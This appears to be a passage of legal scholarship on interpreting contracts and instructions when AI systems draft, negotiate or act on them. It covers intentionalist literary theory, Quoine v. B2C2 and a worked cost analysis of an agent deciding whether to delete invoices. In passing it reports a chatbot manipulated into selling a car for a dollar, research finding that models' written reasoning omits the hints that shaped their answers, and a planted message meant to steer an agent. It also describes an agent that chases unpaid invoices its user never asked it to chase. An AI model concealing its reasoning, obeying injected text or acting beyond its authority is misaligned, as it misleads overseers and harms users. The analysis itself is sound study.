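Arbel and Hoffman argued in 2024 that courts could ask language models what disputed contract terms mean. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein replied in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that no experiment could show that such a method is correct, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". The hidden clauses are meant to answer this objection, and they do for one task, predicting a clause that the parties wrote. They do not supply a correct answer when all the words are visible and the parties understood them differently. In the sale of cotton from the *Peerless*, the full text of the contract would still have fit two ships of that name. Arbel and Hoffman themselves cite the chicken contract as a deal between parties from different communities, where a model working from the text might miss what matters.

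Jonathan Choi objects, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, that the answers depend heavily on how a user phrases the question, which model he uses and how he processes its output. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated some of Choi's results for one model and found that rewording changed the verdict at most 3 per cent of the time on two of his five legal questions, but between 28 and 52 per cent of the time on two others. They add that people disagree with one another at least as much. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human readers are consistent, but it does little to help a litigant whose question is one of the unstable ones.

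In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2026), Brandon Waldon, who led the study of 25 insurance terms, and other linguists and legal scholars warn that users can easily steer a model towards the answer they already favour. A lawyer could try twenty versions of a question and show the court only the one that best supports their case. Arbel and Hoffman would require each side to disclose its model, settings and exact question, and would let the other side run its own test. The judge would then weigh the results as evidence.

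Asking several models is a limited safeguard because they tend to make the same mistakes. All six models missed five of the clauses, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Their agreement may show only that a clause is common in the market, which is little help to a party who bargained for something different.

Arbel and Hoffman also suggest that parties could name a language model in the contract, so that neither side can choose a favourable one after a dispute begins. Both could then run the draft through the model before signing and see how it would fill each gap. If they leave a gap open after seeing the model's prediction, they may have accepted that prediction. But one of them may have disliked it and kept quiet to avoid losing the deal, and the signed text would be the same either way.

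## Text without an author: whether words need an intention to mean anything

When a language model interprets a contract for a court, people have chosen the words it interprets. When a model writes the words itself, there may be no intention behind them. Long before software could negotiate a sale, literary critics argued about whether such a text can mean anything.

In *Against Theory* (1982), the American critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone walking by the sea who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" written in the sand. She can read it without asking who wrote it. Then a wave leaves the second stanza below the first. In *Against Theory, now with bots!*, Siraganian sets out two possible explanations. The walker can suppose that an agent capable of intentions made the marks, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or she can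 attribute them to a mechanical process such as erosion. If the process was mechanical, according to Knapp and Michaels, the marks are only "accidental likenesses of language" and mean nothing. A submarine then surfaces, and scientists aboard cheer because their experiment has worked. Since the marks do have authors, the walker can go back to reading them.

Pettersson points to an earlier example of this kind from the critic P. D. Juhl, who in 1980 discussed texts typed by a monkey or produced on a rock by erosion. Knapp and Michaels concluded from their example that a text's meaning and its author's intention are the same thing, so it makes no sense to debate how much weight a reader should give to intention.

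### What literary readers look for

E. D. Hirsch had already defended intentionalism, the view that a text means what its author intended, in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). He argued that the same words can support several readings and that only the author's intention makes one of them correct. He added that the words must be capable of conveying what the author intended, which rules out Humpty Dumpty's use of "glory". Holloway (2025) defends a version of intentionalism on which the author's intentions are necessary and sufficient to fix a literary work's meaning. Knapp and Michaels agreed with Hirsch that the object of interpretation is the author's intention, but objected that he recommended looking for it as if a reader could look for anything else.

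The opposing tradition goes back to W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946) they accepted that a poem's words "come out of a head, not out of a hat", but denied that the poet's design is a standard for judging the result. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what he was trying to do. If he failed, a critic has to look outside the poem for evidence of an intention that never took effect in it. This argument was mainly about judging poems, but in 1970 Beardsley extended it to meaning. He pointed out that people can interpret computer-generated poems that nobody meant. He also cited a misprint that described a man as "filled with righteous indigestion". The writer presumably meant "indignation", but readers laugh because they understand the printed word.

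The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer gave more weight to the reader's position. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argued that people always read from within the assumptions of their own time, so their understanding goes beyond what the author had in mind. One of his examples was a judge deciding what an old statute requires in a new case. His approach suits statutes better than contracts, because contracting parties fix their terms on a particular date. That is why later inflation did not change the meaning of the chalet leases.

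Hypothetical intentionalism lies between the positions of Hirsch and Beardsley. The American philosopher Jerrold Levinson, developing an idea of William Tolhurst's, held in 1992 that a literary work means what a suitably informed audience would most reasonably take its author to have intended. This audience knows the language, the genre, the author's earlier work and the public facts of his life, but does not consult his diary or his private statements about what he meant.

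Levinson's audience is very close to the law's reasonable recipient, who also knows the background but not what the writer kept to himself. The two standards have different justifications, however. Critics asked Levinson why readers should keep to their best guess if the writer's diary later turns up and proves it wrong. He answered that literature is a public practice with its own rules. A court can give a stronger reason for keeping to the reasonable reading, because someone may have acted on it. The law also gives up that reading if the recipient knew at the time that the writer didn't mean it.

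These views lead to different answers about the stanza in the sand once the walker has decided that only waves were involved.

| View | Does the stanza mean anything? | Nearest standard in contract law |
|---|---|---|
| Hirsch | No, because nobody willed a meaning | The speaker's intention |
| Knapp and Michaels | No, and it is not even language | The speaker's intention |
| Beardsley | Yes, it means what those words mean in English | Plain meaning |
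| Gadamer | Unclear, since he assumes a text that somebody has handed down | None |
| Levinson | Probably not, since the audience knows there was no author | The reasonable recipient |

### From the beach to the statute book

Stanley Fish, once a leading advocate of the view that readers make meaning, rejected that view and applied Knapp and Michaels's argument to law in 2005. As Siraganian recounts, he imagined a rock that seems to have the word "help" carved into it. Anyone who learns that erosion made the marks will stop trying to interpret them. Fish was attacking textualism, the approach of the American judge Antonin Scalia, who held that courts should apply what a statute says, not what its authors meant.

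The law professor Ann Althouse called the comparison "ridiculous, because no one ratified the rock formation", in a remark quoted in the Acton Institute's *Textual interpretation*. Her reply makes intention matter when people adopt the words of a law, whoever or whatever composed them. The same is true of contracts. Suppose waves leave a message on a beach offering Ben forty loaves a week, signed "Anna". Ben may reasonably believe that she wrote it, but she owes him nothing, because she has done nothing to convey an offer. Emery treated a forged telegram the same way. If Anna photographs the marks and sends Ben the picture, she has made an offer in words that no one composed.

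In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) argue that law does not need an intending author. They cite an act that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted in 2023, which ChatGPT had drafted from a councillor's 49-word prompt. The example shows that the drafter of a valid law need not have intentions, but not that a law can exist without anyone intending to adopt it, since the councillors voted for the text.

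Intentionalists also argue from words with more than one meaning. Knapp and Michaels (2005), in *Not a Matter of Interpretation*, take the sentence "I took the boat out on the bay". A bay can be a body of water or a reddish-brown horse. Scalia thought the word "boat" settles which is meant. But a speaker strapping a dinghy to a horse could use the same sentence and mean the horse. Knapp and Michaels conclude that context is only evidence of what the speaker meant. A reader who did not care what the speaker meant would have no reason to prefer one dictionary sense to another, and the sentence would mean everything its words can mean.

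In *Is That English You're Speaking?*, the law professors Alexander and Prakash (2004) argued that a reader must know which language the writer intended to use before interpreting the words. For example, *canard* means a duck in French and a false story in English. They also imagined Schmenglish, a language that looks exactly like English but in which the words mean different things. A reader can't tell from the page alone whether a text is in English or Schmenglish.

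Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *Word Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, replies that these examples involve the wrong intention. Someone may intend to speak French and wrongly think that *canard* means "pig". He means a pig, but the word still means a duck, which is how others can tell he has made a mistake. So words have meanings in a language that do not depend on what the speaker wanted to say. A sentence that looks the same in English and Schmenglish has one meaning in each language.

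He is right that words have such meanings, but he admits that a judge must still choose a language. In contract law, a court can choose one without relying on the speaker's actual intention. Laura's "4/5" means 4 May in British notation and 5 April in American notation, and a court would ask which one the hire firm had reason to think she was using. The court still relies on an intention, but it is the one a reasonable reader would attribute to her, and it stands even if she did not have it.

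Strict intentionalists can accept that result. Alexander and Prakash distinguish a text's actual meaning, which is what its author intended, from its authoritative meaning, which is what an official interpreter declares it to be. The two can differ whenever the interpreter is not allowed to consider some of the evidence of intention. On their view, the objective theory would be a rule restricting evidence, not a theory of what contracts mean.

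### A thousand widgets for a thousand dollars

Toomey reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the objective theory implies about machines. He imagines two large language models with no connection to anyone's business. One produces a message offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and the other produces an acceptance. A reasonable observer would see an offer and an acceptance. If only outward signs matter, the two models have made a contract, which Toomey considers absurd.

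One of Toomey's two reasons, as Hoffman summarises them, is that the messages may mean nothing. On accounts like Grice's, meaning depends on what a speaker is trying to communicate, and Toomey thinks a language model is not trying to communicate anything. Many philosophers believe that sentences also have a literal meaning, but in his view these philosophers still require an intentional source before a string of words counts as an act of communication. Clouds that happened to spell out a line from a film, for example, would not be communicating anything.

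Clouds and waves are imperfect comparisons, however, because they match English by coincidence, whereas a language model produces English because its developers trained it on text people wrote. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that this history may be enough to connect a model's words to things in the world, much as a person can refer to Aristotle because others have passed on the name. If so, "widgets" in the first message refers to widgets.

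But an offer requires more than meaningful words. Readers of a grammar book may understand the sentence "I can do 1,000 widgets for $1,000", but the publisher has not offered to sell them widgets. Toomey's first reason is therefore more convincing as a claim that nobody made an offer than as a claim that the words were meaningless. Even the claim that nobody made an offer depends on what the systems can do. Knapp and Michaels thought the only real issue about talking computers was whether computers can have intentions, which they regarded as an empirical question. Siraganian thought the answer was still no. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay cite their own experiments as evidence that AI agents persist with goals after repeated failures and form negotiation strategies nobody programmed. Such behaviour makes it harder to deny outright that AI systems can have intentions, though pursuing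 a goal is not the same as intending a hearer to recognise what one means.

Toomey's other reason would apply even if the words were meaningful. He argues that the usual justifications for enforcing contracts, including autonomy and reliance, all concern people's mental states. Neither model made a choice that deserves respect, and neither will be disappointed if the widgets never arrive. He infers that the strong form of the objective theory is wrong because it would enforce an agreement that no one has reason to enforce. In his view, this leaves Solan's version, in which outward signs matter only as evidence.

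Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, had started from much the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion. He compared the objective theory to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot reliably tell its written answers from a person's. Courts already judge assent by outward behaviour, so he thought a sufficiently advanced AI could be a party to a contract without a human-like mind. He acknowledged that the objective theory may be only a way of proving that a contract exists, and that contract law might not be able to settle who counts as a legal person.

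That last point exposes a weakness in Toomey's example. His two models lack minds, but they also lack legal personality, money and widgets. Even Holmes could decline to enforce their agreement because there is nobody to sue. A fairer test would remove only the minds. Gervais and Nay report that in several American states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Suppose such a company owns 1,000 widgets and agrees to sell them to a human shopkeeper, who then turns away another supplier. No human mind is behind this particular sale, but the shopkeeper's reliance is a good reason to enforce it.

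Toomey could answer that this reason still refers to the shopkeeper's mind. That is true and supports his broader claim that contract law would be pointless without people who have plans and expectations. But it does not make the objective theory a rule of evidence, because the law protects the shopkeeper whatever the seller meant, just as it bound Ayer to a price that his own telegraph form proved he had never chosen. Cohen treats the evidentiary theory as only one of four that courts use. If Toomey is right about what models lack, there would also be no contract for the widgets under the two-part test in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, because neither model believed that the other was serious.

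### Finding a person behind the program

American legislatures dealt with automated contracting long before language models could bargain. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 49 states have adopted, provides that the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the official comment, which Hoffman quotes, the necessary intention comes from people's decisions to program the machine and use it. A federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, has a similar rule. Hoffman thinks Toomey dismisses these statutes too quickly.

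Section 14 does not cover Toomey's two models, because it concerns the electronic agents "of the parties" and those models do not act for any party. When two firms' programs make a deal, Section 14 establishes that the deal can be a contract but leaves its terms to the rest of contract law. If the programs used an ambiguous word, a court must still decide what the word means.

Toomey regards the intention that such statutes attribute to users as a fiction that needs justifying. This is easy for a parking machine, because its owner chose the price and posted the terms. But a piece published by the University of Ottawa argues that people who use AI to make contracts are not "offerors" in any familiar sense, because they do not know whether or when the system will make an offer, or on what terms. In their comments, the drafters of the Uniform Act treat an electronic agent as a tool that works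 within preset programming, but suggest that courts could adapt the definition if programs became able to act autonomously.

Gervais and Nay think the objection relies on too demanding a view of intention. They describe legal intent as a tool for deciding who is responsible, not as a description of someone's mental state. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, and hold employers responsible for acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. In contract law, intent separates enforceable commitments from mere talk. When software makes the deal, the decision to deploy it for that purpose supplies the intent. The AI system's conduct counts as that of the people or firms who use it, and the system does not become a legal person.

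This explains why a deployer can be bound, but not what she is bound to, and Hoffman calls these separate questions. Her decision to deploy a purchasing program does not show whether "vests" in last night's order meant undershirts or waistcoats. Hoffman also thinks Gervais and Nay go too far in claiming that contract law has never depended on what anyone actually thought. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, for instance, it can matter whether one party knew what the other meant.

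Under another proposal, which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin attributes to a writer named Oliver, anyone who deploys such a program makes an open offer to contract on whatever terms the program proposes. Courts would then not need to ask what the program believed. Taken literally, though, the proposal would bind a firm to terms that no sensible person would expect it to accept. For example, a customer persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for one dollar. A court could refuse to enforce that bargain for the same reason that Hartog lost, since the customer plainly knew that the dealer did not mean it.

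The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's model law on automated contracting has a rule that would let a court reach this result without considering the chatbot's state of mind. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, the deployer is not responsible for an action it could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. The rule resembles section 201 of the *Restatement* because it depends on what each side knew or had reason to know. Gilbert + Tobin worry that the rule will be uncertain in practice, because people who use AI can expect it to do unexpected things.

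Hoffman's main complaint is that disputes will rarely resemble the widget case. In one of his examples, a company's purchasing agent makes 12,000 deals with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause requiring the company to cover certain supplier losses. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices without reading the clause. No human meant to agree to it, but the suppliers have shipped their goods and the company has kept them.

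If firms could avoid liability by blaming their AI agents, they would have a reason to deploy agents widely and supervise them little. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

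### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Attributing a program's acts to its user becomes harder when a legal rule depends on knowledge. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. The software normally set its prices from market data on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, who had written most of the software, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there was too little data.

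In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. Orders dried up, and B2C2's software began to quote the fallback price. Quoine's system then wrongly calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,090 bitcoin, some 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin each.

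Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for unilateral mistake, the doctrine behind the hare skins case, because any human trader would have realised that the price was wrong. But no human on either side knew of the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority looked to what the programmer, Boonen, had known or believed from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. Gilbert + Tobin explain that the programs were deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same outputs, and that the judges treated them as "mere machines" with no minds of their own. B2C2 might have lost if Boonen had set the fallback price expecting that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and had meant to profit from the mistake, but the judges found that he had not.

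The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not trade for them at prices far from the market, and that this mistake did not count because it was not about the terms of the trades. The judges in *Smith v. Hughes* had drawn the same distinction in the dispute over oats. Quoine lost by four to one.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it unrealistic to look to the knowledge of a programmer who could not have foreseen these events. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

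### Reading an agent's reasoning

Boonen could testify about why he chose 10 bitcoin, and a court could check his account against the code. Suppose instead that Ben gives an AI agent the instruction "Buy flour when the price is good". One night a mill's agent leaves out a zero and offers sacks at £2 instead of £20, and Ben's agent orders 500. If Ben had known of the mistake and placed the order himself, he could not have held the mill to the price.

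The majority's test in *Quoine* does not fit this order well. The developers of the language model may never have thought about flour. Ben wrote the instruction, but he did not choose a price or expect a mistake. If a court considers only their knowledge, the mill has to sell £10,000 worth of flour for £1,000. The test would also favour deployers who know as little as possible about what their agents do.

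The mill's lawyer might therefore want to see how the agent reasoned. Many AI agents write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a log may preserve it. Hoffman warns that lawyers may confuse provenance records with fidelity records. A provenance record shows the agent's instructions, its authority, the tools it used and the commitments it made. A fidelity record would show why the agent acted as it did. Companies are building good provenance records, but Hoffman doubts that reliable fidelity records exist for most current models.

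His doubt rests partly on 2025 research by Anthropic, an AI company. The researchers planted hints that changed a model's answers, then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from that year, mentioned the hints only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse. Hoffman adds that developers' incentives can keep reasoning out of the visible log.

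A log that contains the words "the seller has dropped a zero" would still be useful to the mill, since it shows at least that the system had registered the error. A log that does not mention the error proves much less. Suppose that the error influenced the agent in 100 of 200 such orders, and that the agent mentions it in a quarter of those 100 and in none of the others. Then 175 logs do not mention the error, and 75 of them come from orders it influenced. The lack of a mention therefore lowers the chance that the error influenced the agent only from 50 per cent to 43 per cent. These figures are invented apart from the quarter, which comes from work with planted hints and may not hold in commercial bargaining.

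Asking the agent afterwards is no better. A human witness may lie or forget, but she testifies about something she once thought. A language model asked why it bought the flour composes a new explanation and may give a different one the next day. Hoffman drafts a contract clause that would bar both sides from using either side's agent logs to interpret the deal, except in several kinds of dispute, including those about fraud and about whether an agent exceeded its authority.

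The mill may not need the agent's reasoning. If the provenance record shows that Ben's agent had looked up that day's prices and found flour at around £20, a court could ask what a reasonable trader with that information would have concluded. Mance takes this approach, and the American "reason to know" standard works the same way. The court would have to consider only information the agent actually retrieved, since an agent with internet access could have found almost anything.

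A record of this kind is less helpful when the words are ambiguous and neither agent had any evidence of what the other side wanted. Hoffman suggests that a court could then choose the reading that best fits everything around the text, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin recommended for statutes and precedents. Dworkin compared judges to novelists who take turns writing chapters, each continuing the story as well as possible. But if two agents have never dealt with each other and have only loose instructions, the court may have no earlier chapters to continue. Hoffman thinks that the problem of the two ships called *Peerless*, which law teachers treat as an oddity, could become common in trade between such agents.

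## An AI agent given an ambiguous instruction: which standard it should follow

When two firms' agents make a deal, a court may have to work out what their messages meant. But each agent first had to interpret an instruction from its own user, which can be just as ambiguous. Suppose Nadia, who runs a small plumbing firm, lets an AI agent work in her files and email. In January she tells it, "Clear out last year's invoices." The agent finds 340 of them in the folder she uses every day. She may want them deleted or moved to an archive.

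Nadia is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Three standards familiar from contract law could apply to her instruction:

- **Her actual intention.** If Nadia wanted the invoices out of her way but still available to her accountant, the instruction means "archive".
- **A typical user's meaning.** This is what most people who give an agent this instruction want. Suppose that 60 per cent of them want deletion. The instruction then means "delete", whatever Nadia had in mind. Holmes's normal speaker of English is the nearest legal equivalent.
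- **The meaning to a reasonable recipient who knows what this agent knows.** The agent has seen that Nadia moved the previous year's invoices to an archive folder last January, and that she has promised her accountant to keep her records for a tax inspection. A reasonable reader with that information would archive.

Here the first and third standards agree. They would differ if Nadia had decided last night to delete everything and told nobody, because she would mean deletion but the reasonable recipient would still archive. The third standard also lets the recipient use more facts than a court would allow in a contract case. Courts exclude facts that only one party could see, in fairness to the other. An agent that uses an old email to understand Nadia isn't being unfair to anyone, even if she has forgotten that it can read the email.

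### What each mistake costs

A judge in a contract case usually has to choose one meaning, but an agent can sometimes choose an action that is tolerable under either meaning.

Suppose deleting the invoices when Nadia wanted them archived would cost her £1,000, mostly for reconstructing her records. Archiving them when she wanted them deleted would cost £10, because she would have to delete them later. Asking her which she wants would cost £5 in lost time. If *p* is the probability that she wants them deleted, the expected cost is £1,000 × (1 − *p*) for deleting and £10 × *p* for archiving.

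| Probability that she wants deletion | Delete | Archive | Ask | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | £850 | £1.50 | £5 | Archive |
| 60 per cent | £400 | £6 | £5 | Ask |
| 95 per cent | £50 | £9.50 | £5 | Ask |
| 99.8 per cent | £2 | £9.98 | £5 | Delete |

The second row describes an agent that knows only what typical users mean. Deletion is the most likely reading, but deleting has by far the highest expected loss, so the agent should ask. If the archive folder and the email to the accountant make archiving 85 per cent likely, the first row applies and the agent should archive without asking. Given these losses, it should archive whenever *p* is below 50 per cent, delete only when *p* is above 99.5 per cent, and otherwise ask.

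The answer depends on the costs as well as the probabilities. If a question cost £8, because Nadia was on a roof with her phone in the van, the agent in the second row should archive. If instead the firm had a legal duty to erase customers' details in the invoices, keeping the invoices by mistake might cost £500, and archiving would be cheaper than asking only when *p* was below 1 per cent.

Asking does not always prevent a mistake, because people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. Suppose the agent asks "Delete these files?" and one in a hundred users who want an archive clicks "yes" out of habit. In the second row, that adds £4 to the expected cost of asking (40 per cent × 1 per cent × £1,000), which brings it to £9 and makes archiving the better choice.

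Researchers worked out the general logic before anyone had deployed agents like Nadia's. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, describes a game in which a person and a robot share the person's goals, but only the person knows what they are, so the robot has to learn them from what she does. Their later paper on a robot with an off switch showed that such a robot has a reason to let a person stop it only while it is unsure of her goals, because her decision gives it information about them. Likewise, an agent that overestimates its own accuracy, putting *p* at 99.8 per cent when it should be 95, will delete the invoice files without asking.

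In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's stated goal to an incomplete contract. No contract covers every situation, but people manage because courts and shared customs fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that an AI system would need some equivalent. At the time, engineers mostly wrote these goals as mathematical functions. Language models can use a lot of human custom to interpret an ordinary sentence, so the difficulty now is deciding which customs and evidence should count.

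### Why the agent should aim at what Nadia meant

Most of the reasons for holding people to what their words appear to mean don't apply between Nadia and her agent. Ayer's customer might already have resold the laths, but the agent has made no plans for the invoices that a misunderstanding would upset. It has no bargain of its own to protect, and Nadia gains nothing by misleading it about what she wants. It would be strange to tell her to accept the loss of her records because most people who use her words want deletion.

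The agent may also have better evidence of intent than a court. Judges hear about intentions months or years later from people with money at stake. Nadia's agent has records she made before anything went wrong, and it can usually ask her what she meant.

Nadia may not have intended either outcome. Someone who wants a tidy folder may give no thought to where the files go. If the agent asks, she has to make a decision rather than report one she had already made. If it cannot ask, it has to estimate what she would choose, which goes beyond interpretation. Archiving is attractive then because it leaves the decision open.

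The case for intention also weakens once there is a dispute. If the agent deletes the invoices and Nadia claims £1,000 from the company that sold her the agent, she has a reason to say she meant "archive" even if she did not. The company does have a bargain to protect. A court would sensibly ask what her instruction conveyed given the records the agent had, rather than rely on her later account.

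### Why an outside standard helps

Nadia needs to know roughly how her agent will act on her instructions. If it relies on its own changing estimate of what she wants, it may treat the same instruction differently in January and June, and she may never learn why. A reasonable-recipient standard makes the agent easier to check, because an auditor can compare the instruction, the files the agent had opened and the action it took without reconstructing what Nadia was thinking.

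A typical user's meaning might be even easier for users to predict, but only if they know what is typical. The people Solan and colleagues questioned in the park overestimated how many others shared their reading, and Nadia may also assume that everyone uses "clear out" as she does.

An outside standard also protects Nadia from an agent that misjudges what she wants. The agent might conclude from one irritable email that she hates keeping old paperwork. A developer that sells storage might train an agent that is too quick to assume users want to keep everything. A stranger might send Nadia a message containing the line "Nadia always prefers permanent deletion", hoping the agent will believe it. If the only test is the agent's sincere estimate of her intention, the agent passes in all three cases.

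An agent may also act on wishes that Nadia never expressed. Suppose it notices that twelve invoices are unpaid, infers that she would like the money, and sends the customers stern reminders. It may be right about what she would like, but she did not ask it to chase anyone, and she may have had reasons to wait. On Grice's account, such wishes are not part of what a speaker means, but an agent trying to please its user can easily confuse the two. Comparing its action with what she communicated helps expose the mistake.

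### Intention as the target, communication as the limit

The two sets of arguments are compatible if the agent tries to do what Nadia meant but may only take steps that her words and conduct could reasonably be taken to authorise. It can use other evidence about her to choose among those steps, but not to add new ones.

"Clear out" covers both deleting and archiving, so the agent can treat the archive folder as a reason to choose archiving, even though Nadia did not create the folder to tell the agent anything. If the folder also shows that she usually archives receipts at the same time, the agent should mention the receipts but leave them where they are, because she asked only about invoices.

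The combination works less well when caution is itself risky. If the law requires the firm to erase a customer's details by Friday, an agent that archives everything and waits may do more damage than one that deletes. The limits of what Nadia authorised are also not always clear. "Last year's invoices" might include bills from her suppliers, and a judge and an agent could disagree about that. So when the agent decides whether a step is authorised, it needs to consider the harm a mistake would do, just as it does when choosing between readings, and it can allow itself more latitude for steps that Nadia can undo.

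Suppose she writes instead, "Permanently delete last year's invoices," because she believes that her accountant has copies. The agent can see from her email that he does not. Her instruction is clear, and she is mistaken only about the facts. Under *Smith v. Hughes*, a seller who noticed a mistake like that could keep quiet and still hold the buyer to the contract. But an agent that deleted the invoices without telling her would fail its principal, even though it followed her instruction. It should tell her that the accountant has no copies and let her decide.

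### How the law reads an agent's instructions

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, combines intention and appearances in much the same way. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), drafted principally by the law professor Deborah DeMott, an agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes that the principal wishes him to do it, based on what the principal has communicated to him by words or conduct. His authority therefore depends on his reasonable belief about the principal's wishes rather than on the wishes themselves.

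The *Restatement* also explains how an agent should interpret what he is told:

1. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs.
2. If he does not, he should adopt the meaning that a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty of loyalty.
3. He must judge this when he acts. Permission that was clear on Monday may no longer cover the same act on Thursday if he has learned something important in between.

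This standard resembles section 201 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, except that it includes a duty of loyalty. A buyer with no indication of what the seller means may keep to the reading that suits him. An agent, as a fiduciary, must put the principal's interests before his own. DeMott connected this duty with interpretation in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014). A loyal agent does not use a gap in the instructions or a literal reading of them to do what he knows the principal would not want.

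Courts have also decided who bears the loss when a reasonable agent guesses wrong. In *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant wrote to agents in Mauritius ordering 500 tons of sugar, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. They could buy only about 400 tons within his price limit, and they shipped it. He refused it, claiming that he had wanted a single cargo of roughly the stated size. The House of Lords held that his letter was ambiguous and that he had to accept the shipment because the agents had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading.

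The agents could hardly have asked for clarification, because a letter took weeks to travel from Mauritius to Liverpool. In *European Asian Bank v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Robert Goff observed that an agent with modern communications may have to clear up an obvious ambiguity before he acts. Under the stricter rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an agent who should have noticed that his instructions were ambiguous had authority only for what the principal actually meant, except in an emergency.

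That rule and its emergency exception both suit Nadia's agent. The agent can ask her in seconds, but if the disk holding the invoices were failing, the agent could reasonably copy them elsewhere before reaching her.

These rules do not directly govern software. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third)* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so Nadia's "agent" is legally closer to a tool. The risk of losing his commission or paying damages for misreading instructions makes a human agent careful. Software has no money to lose, so its developers have to design it to be careful, and they or the user have to bear any liability.

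### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, using background knowledge and the user's history where available. When it knows little about the user, it should assume goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". The model should therefore start by assuming a typical user and revise that assumption when it has evidence about the particular user.

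The document also limits what a model may do with its understanding of someone. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message them unprompted. The assistant also may not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal, which addresses the worry about self-serving interpretations. If a message seems to contain a mistake, such as a missing "not", the model should lean towards checking before it does anything with serious consequences.

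For agents, OpenAI adds a "scope of autonomy", an agreement between user and model on which tasks the model may take on, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. The model may not go outside the agreed scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. The scope should not be so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial steps, because people who do that get used to confirming everything. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date these rules to September 2025 and compare the model to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. According to the notes, the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concerned other subjects, such as teenagers and false premises.

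Two of OpenAI's examples closely resemble Nadia's instruction. In one, a user asks a model to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it, which OpenAI attributes to the model misunderstanding its task. In the other, a user asks for help with a crowded inbox, including "deleting old promotional emails". In the recommended reply, the model offers to archive them instead and waits for an answer. Because "deleting" is unambiguous, the model is proposing a safer action rather than interpreting the word. If it archived the emails without asking, it would be replacing the user's instruction with its own preference.

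The general rule is that an agent unsure of a user's goals should minimise the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding, which is close to the calculation for the invoices. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which guides the training of its Claude models, asks the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who asks for help making an essay flow better probably does not want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Anthropic also distinguishes what a person immediately wants from her deeper goals and from standards she would not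 think to mention. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug and it notices another, it should point out the second but need not fix it.

The model should look for the "most plausible interpretation" of what its principals want and ask when there is "genuine ambiguity". A 60 to 40 split between two readings probably qualifies. When one reading is 95 per cent likely, the ambiguity may no longer seem genuine, but an agent that followed that reading would delete the invoices, with an expected loss ten times that of asking. How much doubt counts as ambiguity therefore has to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic's general reasoning supports this, since it favours firm rules over judgment where errors are severe enough to make predictability critical. "Confirm before permanently deleting records" would be a good candidate for such a rule.

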